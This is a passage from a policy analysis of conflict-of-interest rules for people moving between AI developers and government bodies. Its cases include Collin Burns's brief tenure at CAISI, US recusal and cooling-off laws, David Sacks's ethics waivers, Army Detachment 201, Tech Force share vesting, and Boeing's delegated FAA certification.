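| 6 September | He decided to resign. | He would have had no choice to make about ARIA, except to leave sooner. |
| 18 September | McDonald set out the transition terms. | The terms would cover only the next two weeks. |
| 2 October | Clifford was still chair. | He would lose the chair automatically if he had not resigned. |
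| 6 November | His transition period ended. | Someone else would have chaired ARIA for five weeks. |

The rule would have left ARIA no less time to prepare, since the nine weeks from 31 July to 2 October are about as long as the government allowed between his decision to resign and his departure. But most of the search for a successor would have happened before he joined Anthropic instead of while he was working there. If no successor had been ready, ARIA would have needed a stand-in, like the substitutes French deputies have.

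A law that barred AI company staff from bodies that test or regulate AI would not have covered Clifford, because ARIA does neither. A wider law could cover any public body that funds AI research or buys from an AI developer, but it might include universities and hospitals, many of which need part-time board members with industry experience. The law could instead name ARIA and a few similar funders, but lawmakers would have to think of them before a case like Clifford's arose.

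An incompatibility rule would also have done nothing about what Clifford already knew. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told The Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can weaken the government's position later. Darling wanted a legally required cooling-off period for this reason. When former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic, the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* took into account that he had not had access to inside information for 14 months and would not advise on specific British policies, but accepted that some of what he knew might still be useful. Clifford had no such gap because he was still chairing ARIA when he joined the company.

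## A former Anthropic researcher removed as head of the US testing centre

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead its AI testing centre, CAISI. He was removed within days, reportedly because the White House objected to his time at Anthropic. A ban on holding two posts at once would not have applied to him, because he had left the company before taking the public post. Matt Clifford, by contrast, worked for Anthropic and chaired ARIA at the same time for two months.

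### Four days in April

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hansen, in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, cites Burns's LinkedIn profile as showing that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the government job.

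He started the job during a dispute between his old employer and his new one. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and the two sides went to court.

There are two accounts of what happened next. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's, which relies on anonymous sources. Burns started work on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Two people told the newspaper that officials were concerned about his past work at Anthropic. One of them added that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected.

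The Commerce Department's account does not mention the White House. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on the Thursday that the department had picked Burns but then selected a different director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but did not give a reason.

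The accounts disagree most about who made the decision. They are closer on whether Burns had started, since most people are still being onboarded in their first week. They don't strictly conflict on the reason, because "a different direction" could mean almost anything. The Post's version explains the timing better, as the department had recruited someone whose last employer was on his public profile and then reversed itself within four days. Later reports, such as SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, also give the Anthropic connection as the cause, but seem to rest on the same reporting and add little to it.

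Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and nobody is reported to have objected to that. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic, which was in court with the government, rather than to AI developers in general. Most conflict-of-interest rules treat all former employers alike, but a government might reasonably not want a recent employee of its opponent in a sensitive post. Even so, American law already had a way to deal with a new official's former employer without dismissing the official.

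### The one-year look-back rule

The relevant regulation is 5 CFR 2635.502, which appears in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025). It applies to employees of the executive branch, and its wording was the same in August 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Personal and business relationships* shows. An official has to ask three questions about each piece of work:

1. Does the official have a "covered relationship" with an organisation? One arises if the official worked for it within the last year, as an employee, director, consultant or contractor. A spouse's, parent's or child's current employer counts as well.
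2. Is that organisation a party, or does it represent a party, in a "particular matter involving specific parties"? A contract, an investigation or a lawsuit would qualify.
3. Would a reasonable person who knew the facts question the official's impartiality?

If all three answers are yes, the official must stay out of the matter. For a former employer, this restriction lasts one year after the official resigned. The official makes the first judgement, but an ethics official can make a separate one at any time. The regulation expressly excludes the official's reputation for honesty and integrity from consideration.

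An ethics official can also authorise someone to take part despite the doubt, if the government's interest in having that person outweighs the damage to public confidence. The factors include how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the person would have and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. Someone authorised in this way may not then step aside for the same reason.

#### What Burns could and could not have worked on

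If Burns resigned from Anthropic shortly before he started the job, the rule would have kept him out of the company's affairs until about April 2027. Selling his shares would not have shortened this one-year period. In one of the regulation's examples, an engineer leaves an electronics company for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and cuts all financial ties with the company, but still has to stay out of an aviation contract on which it is a subcontractor.

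A test of an Anthropic model would almost certainly count as a matter involving a specific party. Mythos was the Anthropic model that most worried officials in April, and the centre's job included assessing the national security risks of such models. The rule would therefore have barred the new director from perhaps his most important evaluation. In June the government blocked Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, for nearly three weeks over national security concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Burns would also have had to stay out of any part CAISI played in that decision.

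Another example in the regulation suggests when an ethics official might have let Burns take part. A new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, is assigned to an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage they recently left. The investigation is probably too sensitive for an official to authorise the employee's involvement, but a routine filing by the same brokerage might not be. By the same reasoning, Burns might have received permission to check paperwork on an old Anthropic model, but probably not to evaluate Mythos.

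The rule would have left him free to do a good deal that mattered to Anthropic:

- He had left OpenAI at least sixteen months earlier, so he could have tested its models.
- He could have written testing standards for the whole industry. The regulation allows a Labor Department employee to help draft a safety law for all employers of five or more people, even though the employee's spouse works for a company that the law would cost money. A law of that kind has no specific parties, and neither does a technical standard.
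- He could probably have led a test of a Google model, since Anthropic would not be a party to it. He would then have seen what a rival of his old employer had handed over, and a harsh result might have helped Anthropic.

The last of these is the rule's weakest point for an AI testing centre, because so few companies build frontier models that bad news for one is often good news for the others. Officials worried about a situation the rule does not describe can use the same process to decide whether to step aside, but the regulation largely relies on them to raise the problem.

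Outsiders would also have had trouble finding out what Burns was and wasn't doing. Most officials do not have to file a written recusal statement, and an authorisation is put in writing only if the ethics official chooses to do so or the employee asks. The British government published Ian Hogarth's terms at the AI Security Institute, but the American rule does not require anything similar.

Under the neighbouring regulation, published on CustomsMobile, people who received a special payment from their old employer on leaving must stay out of its affairs for a longer period of two years, unless they get a waiver. The rule covers, roughly, payments worth more than $10,000 that a company decides on after learning that the person may join the government, outside its normal pay arrangements. The accounts of Burns's departure mention only stock that he gave up.

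#### Why a ban on two posts would have missed him

A rule like the French one for deputies who become mayors would have required nothing of Burns, because he had already left Anthropic. The White House would still have had the same complaint, which was about his past job there.

To exclude Burns by law, Congress would have needed a rule closer to ineligibility, such as a bar on anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous year. French law has a similar but shorter bar, of six months, on accountants who have handled a commune's money. Such a rule would deprive an AI testing centre of many of the people who know how to attack a frontier model, because they have recently been paid to build one. But under that rule, Burns would have known before he gave up his shares that the job was closed to him.

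The look-back rule was the milder option, and nobody has reported that the administration considered relying on it. The administration's defenders could say that a director who must step aside whenever Anthropic comes up cannot lead the centre effectively. A deputy could have run the Anthropic work, but would still have answered to Burns on everything else.

### The directors after Burns

Chris Fall had no reported connection with an AI developer. He came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation where he had been a vice-president for nearly four years, and he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned three months after taking over. NDTV reported that the administration had not disclosed why.

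A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In April, the department had called him the next director and praised "the scientific leadership needed to ensure America leads the world", without suggesting the job was temporary. According to MeriTalk, his exit was the centre's second leadership change in three months.

The acting director is Arvind Raman, who also runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026) and was sworn in as NIST director on 30 June, weeks before he became acting head of CAISI. When Fall left, the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

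Raman therefore holds two posts, one of which supervises the other. This is the only overlap in the case, and it involves no company. An incompatibility rule would bar it on both of the usual grounds, because he has to run a large standards agency as well as a testing centre, and nobody between him and the department checks how he runs the centre. In practice governments tolerate this kind of overlap while they look for someone, as French law does when a mayor is absent, but it becomes a problem if the search drags on.

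In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. White House involvement appears to have begun months earlier. In October Reuters relayed a report in The Information that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI six months before. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before 12 October is mid-April, so if the date is right, the White House was helping to run the centre at about the time it reportedly removed Burns as its head.

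The administration planned to move the three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The White House had already left the centre out of at least one programme in its field. When it launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

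In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. The request is mildly reassuring because the centre tests OpenAI's own models, although OpenAI may simply prefer a tester it knows.

### What former officials may not do

Burns joined the government and left it within a week. Section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, sets separate limits on people who leave, including several cooling-off periods of different lengths. The table applies these periods to Burns, assuming he had formally become a federal employee by 23 April.

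| Limit on a former official | Length | Effect on Burns |
|---|---|---|
| May not try to influence the government, for someone else, on a matter with specific parties in which he or she "participated personally and substantially" | Permanent | Very little, unless he worked on a company's case in his four days |
| The same, for matters pending under his or her responsibility in the last year of service | Two years | Any company's evaluation that was under way at the centre that week, if he knew or should have known about it, until April 2028 |
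| May not contact the old department to seek official action on any matter, if he or she was senior enough | One year | The Commerce Department until April 2027, if his salary was high enough |

The rule in the second row is surprisingly heavy for someone who served four days, because a director is responsible for everything in the office. The one-year limit exempts people who served less than sixty days only if they were "special Government employees", a category of temporary advisers. An ordinary official faces the same limit after four days as after ten years.

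The disagreement about onboarding could matter because none of these limits applies to Burns if he had not yet become a federal employee when the department changed its mind.

All three limits restrict contact with officials rather than employment, so Burns could have returned to Anthropic the following Monday. He could also have advised its lobbyists on whom to approach at the Commerce Department, as long as he approached no one himself and obeyed the separate laws on confidential information. Section 207 forbids behind-the-scenes advice in a few situations, such as trade and treaty negotiations, but not in one like this. France is stricter, since its criminal code bars an official who supervised a company from working for it for three years.

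The one-year limit covers people whom a private organisation has lent to an agency under a federal exchange scheme, whatever they earn, so an AI developer's employee seconded to CAISI under that scheme could not lobby it for a year after returning to the developer. The director of the Office of Government Ethics can waive the limit for a well-paid position if it would make qualified people unduly hard to find and a waiver would not create the potential for undue influence. Testing centres that compete with AI developers for staff could make a strong case that they meet the first condition, but the second would be harder to meet if the next employer is likely to be a company the centre tests.

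### From government to the developers

More is known about people who left government for AI companies than about people who came the other way. By August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, had counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials at AI industry companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026).

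The group searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, judged their seniority from their titles and duties, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. This method is good at finding real cases but cannot show how common they are, because the group did not count the senior officials who went elsewhere. The group also defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital firms that back AI start-ups. Fewer officials joined a company that builds frontier models, and presumably fewer still had anything to do with overseeing such a company. The tracker omits Trump's officials. The group says it chose Democrats who are likely to hold power in a future Democratic administration.

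Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and went on to lead a team at Anthropic. In August 2024, while she was director, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing their models. Because such agreements have specific parties, section 207 would probably bar her for life from lobbying the government for Anthropic about its agreement, but it would not stop her from working there. A later director reportedly lost the post for having worked at Anthropic.

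Dean Ball, who complained that Burns had been rewarded "with a punch in the face", has also moved between government and the AI industry. He was a senior policy adviser in the White House science office and left in August 2025, soon after the administration published its AI Action Plan, which he had helped to draft. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* quotes him as saying that he did not leave because of policy disagreement or pressure. He went to a think tank and then to OpenAI to build a team working on the company's frontier AI policy, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

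The longer limits in section 207 barely affect a move like Ball's. A national plan has no specific parties, so its drafters may lobby the government about it for a company once any one-year limit on contacting their old office has expired. As with Cédric O in France, the law applies to dealings with a particular company, and policy advisers mostly deal with all of them at once.

### Whether changing sides changes decisions

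Counting moves does not show whether the moves change how officials behave. Economists have studied this at older regulators, which have thousands of past decisions to compare, and their results are mixed.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann compared US patent examiners' decisions with the jobs they later took. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that went on to hire them. A firm with good applications might both win more patents and attract good examiners, but the examiners were also more lenient towards firms that merely might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them. Together, these findings are hard to explain unless examiners had their next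 job in mind.

In securities enforcement, by contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher. It followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough each case was by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. The lawyers who left were probably tougher because law firms want to hire people who have shown that they can win. However, some lawyers in the Washington office who joined firms with departments specialising in defence against the SEC seem to have gone easier.

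The study cannot fully separate the effects of the lawyers from those of their cases. If the SEC gives its strongest cases to its best lawyers, and law firms hire the best lawyers, the same pattern would appear even if no lawyer were trying to impress a future employer. The study is still evidence against the idea that officials who plan to leave are always lenient.

Banking supervision gives a third kind of evidence. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large collection of public CVs to trace people moving between banks and their federal and state regulators. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if they won jobs by being lenient. Banks seemed to be paying for people who understood the rules, whom they needed most when regulators were enforcing them.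 This "schooling" explanation is kinder to the officials, but it also gives them some reason to keep the rules complicated, since that makes their knowledge worth more. The study covers flows of workers and not individual decisions, so it could miss some favours.

All three studies are about officials who are thinking about their next employer. The concern about Burns was his previous employer, so the studies offer little evidence on whether a former Anthropic researcher would have been too lenient with Anthropic, or too harsh in order to show he wasn't biased. They are more useful for assessing the staff below him, who may well leave for an AI developer.

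Like a patent examiner, a tester gives an opinion on one company's product, often with nobody arguing the other side, and a mild opinion harms the public in ways it may never notice. But a tester who breaks through a model's safeguards shows the skill that a developer's security team wants to hire, much as winning in court shows a prosecutor's skill. This incentive to be tough works better when people outside the office can see the result. AISI publishes some of its findings, but CAISI has stopped publishing, so its testers now have fewer ways to earn a reputation for toughness.

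## US officials allowed to keep their technology company jobs

Collin Burns left Anthropic before he joined the US testing centre, but others have kept their company jobs while serving in the US government. The United States has no general ban on holding a public job and a private one at the same time, but its laws limit which decisions officials may take part in and who may pay them for public work.

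Three recent arrangements relied on those limits. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI while he remained a partner in his investment firm. The Army appointed executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a defence software company, as part-time officers. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme, takes managers on leave from technology companies. The government and company jobs overlap in all three, so a French-style incompatibility rule would have forced these people to choose between them.

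### The limits on outside interests and outside pay

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in government matters in which they have a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics treats the interests of a spouse, minor child or general partner as the official's own. Its guidance on second jobs does the same for an outside employer's interests if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on that employer's finances. An engineer who works for both OpenAI and a federal agency would therefore break the law if she knowingly helped decide whether the agency buys OpenAI's software, even if she owned no shares. The one-year look-back rule that would have applied to Burns is only a regulation, and it covers past employers.

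Section 209 bars anyone outside the government from paying an official for doing government work. Both the payer and the official can go to prison for violating it.

The government can avoid the ban on outside pay by appointing someone as a special government employee, a category for temporary work of no more than 130 days in any 365. Eight members of Congress set out the rules in a September 2025 letter to Sacks (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Any day on which the person receives government pay or does more than trivial tasks counts towards the 130. A private employer may pay a special government employee even for days spent on government business, though Section 208 still applies.

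An agency can waive section 208 for an individual official. Under the regulation in LegalFix's *Waivers issued pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1)*, the agency must first decide that the official's financial interest is too small to be likely to compromise their work.

| | David Sacks | Detachment 201 (Army Reserve) | Tech Force managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | His investment firm could; the government did not | Their companies, plus any pay for reserve duty | The government, while the company gives unpaid leave |
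| Shares | He sold many and kept others | The Army announced no duty to sell | They keep their shares, and those promised earlier still arrive |
| Off limits | Matters that his waivers did not cover | Matters covered by section 208; the Army announced no further limits | Any matter affecting their own company |
| Who checks | The White House's own lawyers | The Army, under the Pentagon's inspector general | The agency where they work |
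| Latest position | He left the post in early 2026 | Seven officers had joined by June 2026 | About 500 engineers by November 2026; the number of company managers is unclear |

### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks was a general partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures when Donald Trump chose him in December 2024 as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He wrote on X that he wanted to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley. Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited a press report that the White House had scaled back the job because he would not give up Craft or become a full-time official.

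Half of a five-day week comes to exactly 130 days a year, so Sacks could keep to the limit only if he did no government work in California, including answering emails.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed a waiver covering Sacks's work on cryptocurrency on 5 March 2025. Its main sentence, quoted by The Lever, lifts any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In federal ethics law, such matters affect a whole class of companies, as a rule for every crypto exchange would. Sacks could therefore help write policy for the industry, but he would still have been barred from working on a licence or lawsuit involving one company in which he held a stake.

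The waiver was based on how small Sacks's remaining crypto holdings were. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. Through Craft, he kept stakes in private crypto companies that made up less than 3.8% of his investments, as well as interests in funds that held digital assets or might buy them later.

The percentage of a person's wealth held in an investment is a weak test of a conflict of interest if that person is rich. For someone with $500 million, 3.8% is $19 million, which most people would find hard to ignore. Warren asked what Sacks's investments were worth in total, because his financial disclosure form was confidential and nobody outside the government could check the figures.

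David Sacks's second waiver covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that a memo the White House posted in June 2025 indicated he was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, later counted 708 technology investments that he still held, 449 of them with ties to AI. Both accounts can be true if he sold his stakes in the companies that build large models and kept stakes in the many that use them. The companies that use the models also gain or lose from AI policy, though each by less.

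The White House wanted Sacks's advice and also decided whether his investments mattered. It has to consult the Office of Government Ethics, but Warrington's memo described the decision as "within the sound discretion of the agency". Trump had fired that office's Senate-confirmed director about a month earlier. Warren asked whether the consultation took place before or after the firing, and what the office had advised.

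Outsiders could not check whether Sacks had stayed within the 130-day limit either. The eight members of Congress calculated that he would have reached it on 29 May 2025 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. The White House had said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser, but it had not published the total.

According to AI Directory, Sacks announced in 2026 that he had reached the 130-day limit and was no longer a special government employee. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that he had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory body. He remained influential. In May, officials told Politico that he had phoned the president and stopped an executive order on AI at the last minute, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after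 Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). An incompatibility rule would have made him choose between Craft and the White House job in January 2025, but it could not have stopped him from phoning the president as a friend.

### Executives in the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They were to serve part-time as senior advisers, and the Army hoped their example would inspire others to serve "without leaving their careers".

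US law also classes reserve officers as special government employees while they are on active duty solely for training. Their companies may therefore keep paying them, but section 208 bars them, as officers, from acting on matters that affect those companies.

Two weeks after the ceremony, Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the four would not step aside from business dealings with the Defense Department. The Army had not explained exactly what they would do. Section 208 restricts a person's work for the government but not their work for a company. Sankar may not use his rank to help Palantir win a contract. The section does not stop him from using what he has learned in uniform when he works on Palantir's defence business the rest of the week, although other laws protect confidential information.

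On 1 July, Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general to ask for an investigation. It pointed out that the executives had kept their company jobs, MeriTalk reported. The Army continued the scheme and commissioned three more people in June 2026, from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and the founding team of Facebook's AI research laboratory. By then Weil had left his OpenAI post, but Bosworth was still at Meta, which builds large AI models.

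The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first four officers with influencing analysis of munitions supplies, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategy for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. The officers advise the Army as a customer and do not test or regulate anyone's products. But their advice about what kind of autonomous system the Army needs can affect which company later sells it one. According to The Next Web, members' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts.

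Section 208 offers little protection at this level because it covers "particular" matters, such as a contract or a rule for one industry, and usually not broad strategy. An executive would risk prosecution for helping to choose between two bids, but might not for shaping the strategy behind them.

### Tech Force and the shares that keep arriving

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched Tech Force in December 2025. Most recruits are early-career engineers who join for two years. OPM also expected more than 100 managers from partner companies to join, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The partners include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, and OPM expects them to nominate some of their employees.

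The managers take unpaid leave of one or two years and draw a government salary. They are ordinary federal employees, so the ban on outside pay applies to them. The difficulty was their restricted stock units, which are shares that a company promises to hand over in instalments. Employees who resign usually lose the shares they have not yet received.

In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that the managers could keep receiving these shares. For example, a company might have promised a manager 1,200 shares in December 2024, to be paid out at 100 a quarter over three years. If she joins a federal agency for all of 2026, she receives 400 of them while she works for the government. If she had resigned from the company instead, she would have lost the 800 shares still to come. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force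 hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) reported that managers also do not have to sell shares they already own.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) explains that outside pay is illegal only if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government work. The lawyers weigh six factors, including how much business the company does with the agency, whether the employee can influence the agency on its behalf, and whether people outside government get the same benefit. The example has no such link because the company promised the shares before anyone discussed Tech Force and would also deliver them during other kinds of leave.

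The lawyers attached conditions to their opinion. Companies should make any discretionary share awards before nominating people, so that an award cannot serve as a reward for going. Leave for government work must not bring better benefits than comparable leave. The opinion also assumes a large listed company with standard pay and does not cover start-ups or top executives, so it fits Microsoft better than a young, unlisted AI developer.

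#### An assumption about recusal

The opinion is about pay, and the lawyers did not examine whether the managers would have conflicts of interest. OPM asked them to assume that Tech Force members would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". They relied on that assumption when they judged that the managers would have little chance to help their employers.

OPM also told them that the members would work on separate technology projects at a middle-to-senior grade and would not make policy. The lawyers saw a possible problem if a small agency had a large contract with the company. They suggested the company might then refuse leave for work at that agency, but did not think the law required it to.

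Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, doubted that recusal would be so easy. OPM wants the recruits to help bring AI into government, and he objected that they would advise on AI while holding AI shares. He told Nextgov/FCW that in the Bush administration "this would have been a no-go". He did not want an ethics lawyer to have to watch over anyone. His objection is strongest for a manager who recommends which AI system an agency should use, since advice against a rival's product helps her employer even if nobody mentions the employer. It is much weaker for a manager who repairs an old payroll database.

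Fortune (2026) reported that Scott Kupor, OPM's director, promised guardrails and ruled out giving company staff power over purchases. That removes the most obvious conflict, but it does not cover a company engineer's report that a purchasing officer reads before choosing what to buy.

Kupor's own shares also became an issue. He reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of stock in Robinhood, a share-trading company that was a Tech Force partner. In *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked OPM's inspector general to investigate. CREW also found it unclear what safeguards would apply when recruits returned to the private sector. The complaint does not establish a breach, but Kupor, who had promised the guardrails, faced questions about his own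 compliance with the rule they were meant to enforce.

### Staff on loan to the US AI Safety Institute

Stanford University paid Rob Reich, a political philosopher there, while he worked full-time at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 until 17 January 2025. The institute later became CAISI, the US testing centre. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalled that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". Congress had never funded the institute, which began with money left over in the Commerce Department's budget.

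US law lets outside organisations, often universities or foundations, pay for someone to become a full-time federal employee. Reich told his audience that people from other countries were often baffled by this law, and that he found it strange himself. He did not name it, but it was probably the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations. An AI developer therefore could not use it to lend its own staff.

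The loan raises little concern that Reich was checking his own employer, because Stanford does not build the models that the institute tested. He was also not closely involved in the testing, which Paul Christiano led. Reich helped set up an international network of AI safety institutes, which started in November 2024 with ten members. He did the job during his sabbatical and left partly because he wanted some of that time for his own projects.

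A foundation would need more scrutiny than a university, because one funded by an AI company's founders could pay for a tester without being an AI company itself. British secondments from the Tony Blair Institute raise a similar worry, that the organisation lending the staff has an interest in policy.

### Whether the government needs these terms

President Kennedy argued for such arrangements in 1961, shortly before Congress passed the current ethics laws. He wanted part-time experts to help with difficult technical problems, and warned that strict rules could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people". The Office of Legal Counsel cites him in its opinion on Tech Force. A company manager who joins the government already takes a pay cut, and losing several years' worth of promised shares could cost far more than the salary.

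Critics reply that the government caused part of the shortage. Nextgov/FCW reported that the administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of federal jobs in 2025. Cynthia Brown, CREW's senior ethics counsel, did not object to hiring from companies but thought recruits should "leave their job and come in" like anyone else. An OPM spokesperson answered that the Justice Department's opinion would help the government recruit top talent for short periods.

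The hiring figures do not show how much letting recruits keep their shares helped. In November 2026 Kupor counted about 500 engineers at work, half the target for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials blamed slow onboarding and the legal preference for veterans, neither of which involves shares. But most of these engineers are early in their careers, and the opinion matters mainly for the company managers. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many managers joined and how many would have joined if they had to give up their shares.

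The American rules can also favour people who keep their ties to their companies. Burns reportedly gave up valuable Anthropic stock to lead the testing centre and lost the job within days, while an OpenAI manager on Tech Force leave can keep both her shares and her job at the company.

### Advice, technical work and oversight

None of these arrangements is known to have put a company's employee in charge of testing that company's models. They are precedents for letting company staff advise the government or build things for it, and recusal suits some of that work well. For example, an engineer on leave from Microsoft who rebuilds a benefits website can recuse herself from decisions about the agency's cloud contract and still do nearly all of her job.

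Recusal works less well for officials who give general advice. Sacks worked on policy for whole industries, so he needed waivers as well as a list of companies to avoid. Recusing himself from everything that touched AI would have removed half of his work.

At an oversight body, the Tech Force terms would be either too strict or too lax, depending on how they were read. Suppose CAISI took on a manager who was on leave from OpenAI. She plainly could not test OpenAI's newest model. Read literally, the promise to avoid "any matter affecting their origin company" would also bar her from working on testing standards, because they apply to OpenAI, and from testing Anthropic's and Google's models, because their failures could help OpenAI. She would have almost nothing left to do. On a narrower reading, she could test those rivals' models, see information the companies had given CAISI in confidence,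 and return to OpenAI a year later still owning her shares.

The government has used a stricter condition before. An earlier exchange programme barred company participants from seeing non-public information of business value, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Exchange Programs’ Ethics Guardrails* (2021). That rule is sensible for someone modernising an agency's computers, but it would stop a company employee from testing an unreleased AI model, because the model is that kind of information.

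## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the US regulator

Company managers on the Tech Force promise to stay out of decisions about their own employer. Boeing engineers, by contrast, judge on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether Boeing's own designs meet the safety rules, and Boeing pays them while they do it. An incompatibility rule would abolish this system. Congress kept it even after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, but tried to protect the engineers from their managers.

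### How a Boeing engineer comes to sign for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate some of its work to qualified private people, who may examine and test aircraft and issue certificates. The practice is older than the FAA, which was created in 1958. For decades the agency appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. Boeing paid the ones it employed, but FAA specialists chose them and dealt with them directly.

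A 2005 rule shifted the choice to the companies. It created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a manufacturer and the manufacturer picks the people. Boeing has held one since 2009. In outline it works like this:

1. Boeing writes a manual of procedures, and the FAA approves it.
2. Boeing sets up a unit inside the company, with an administrator who deals with the FAA, and chooses engineers and inspectors to staff it. At the time of the MAX they had the title of authorised representatives, and they are now called unit members.
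3. For each new aircraft, Boeing proposes how it will show that the design meets each safety rule. The FAA decides which of these findings to keep for its own staff and which to leave to the unit.
4. For a delegated item, a unit member studies the drawings, calculations or test results and signs a finding of compliance, which counts as the FAA's own.
5. The FAA audits the unit and can limit or withdraw the authorisation.

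Suppose Ruth Keller has designed brakes at Boeing for fifteen years and the company puts her in the unit that certifies aircraft for the FAA. She reads her colleagues' test report on a new brake and decides, for the FAA, whether the brake meets the regulation. The next day she may be back at her usual design work. If she refuses to sign, a delivery may slip, and Boeing, which sets her salary, would lose money from the delay.

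The regulations require the company to keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting Keller's decisions as a unit member. This makes her employer responsible for protecting her from itself. In France, by contrast, the budget minister normally appoints the accountant who checks a mayor's payments.

When the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

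### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

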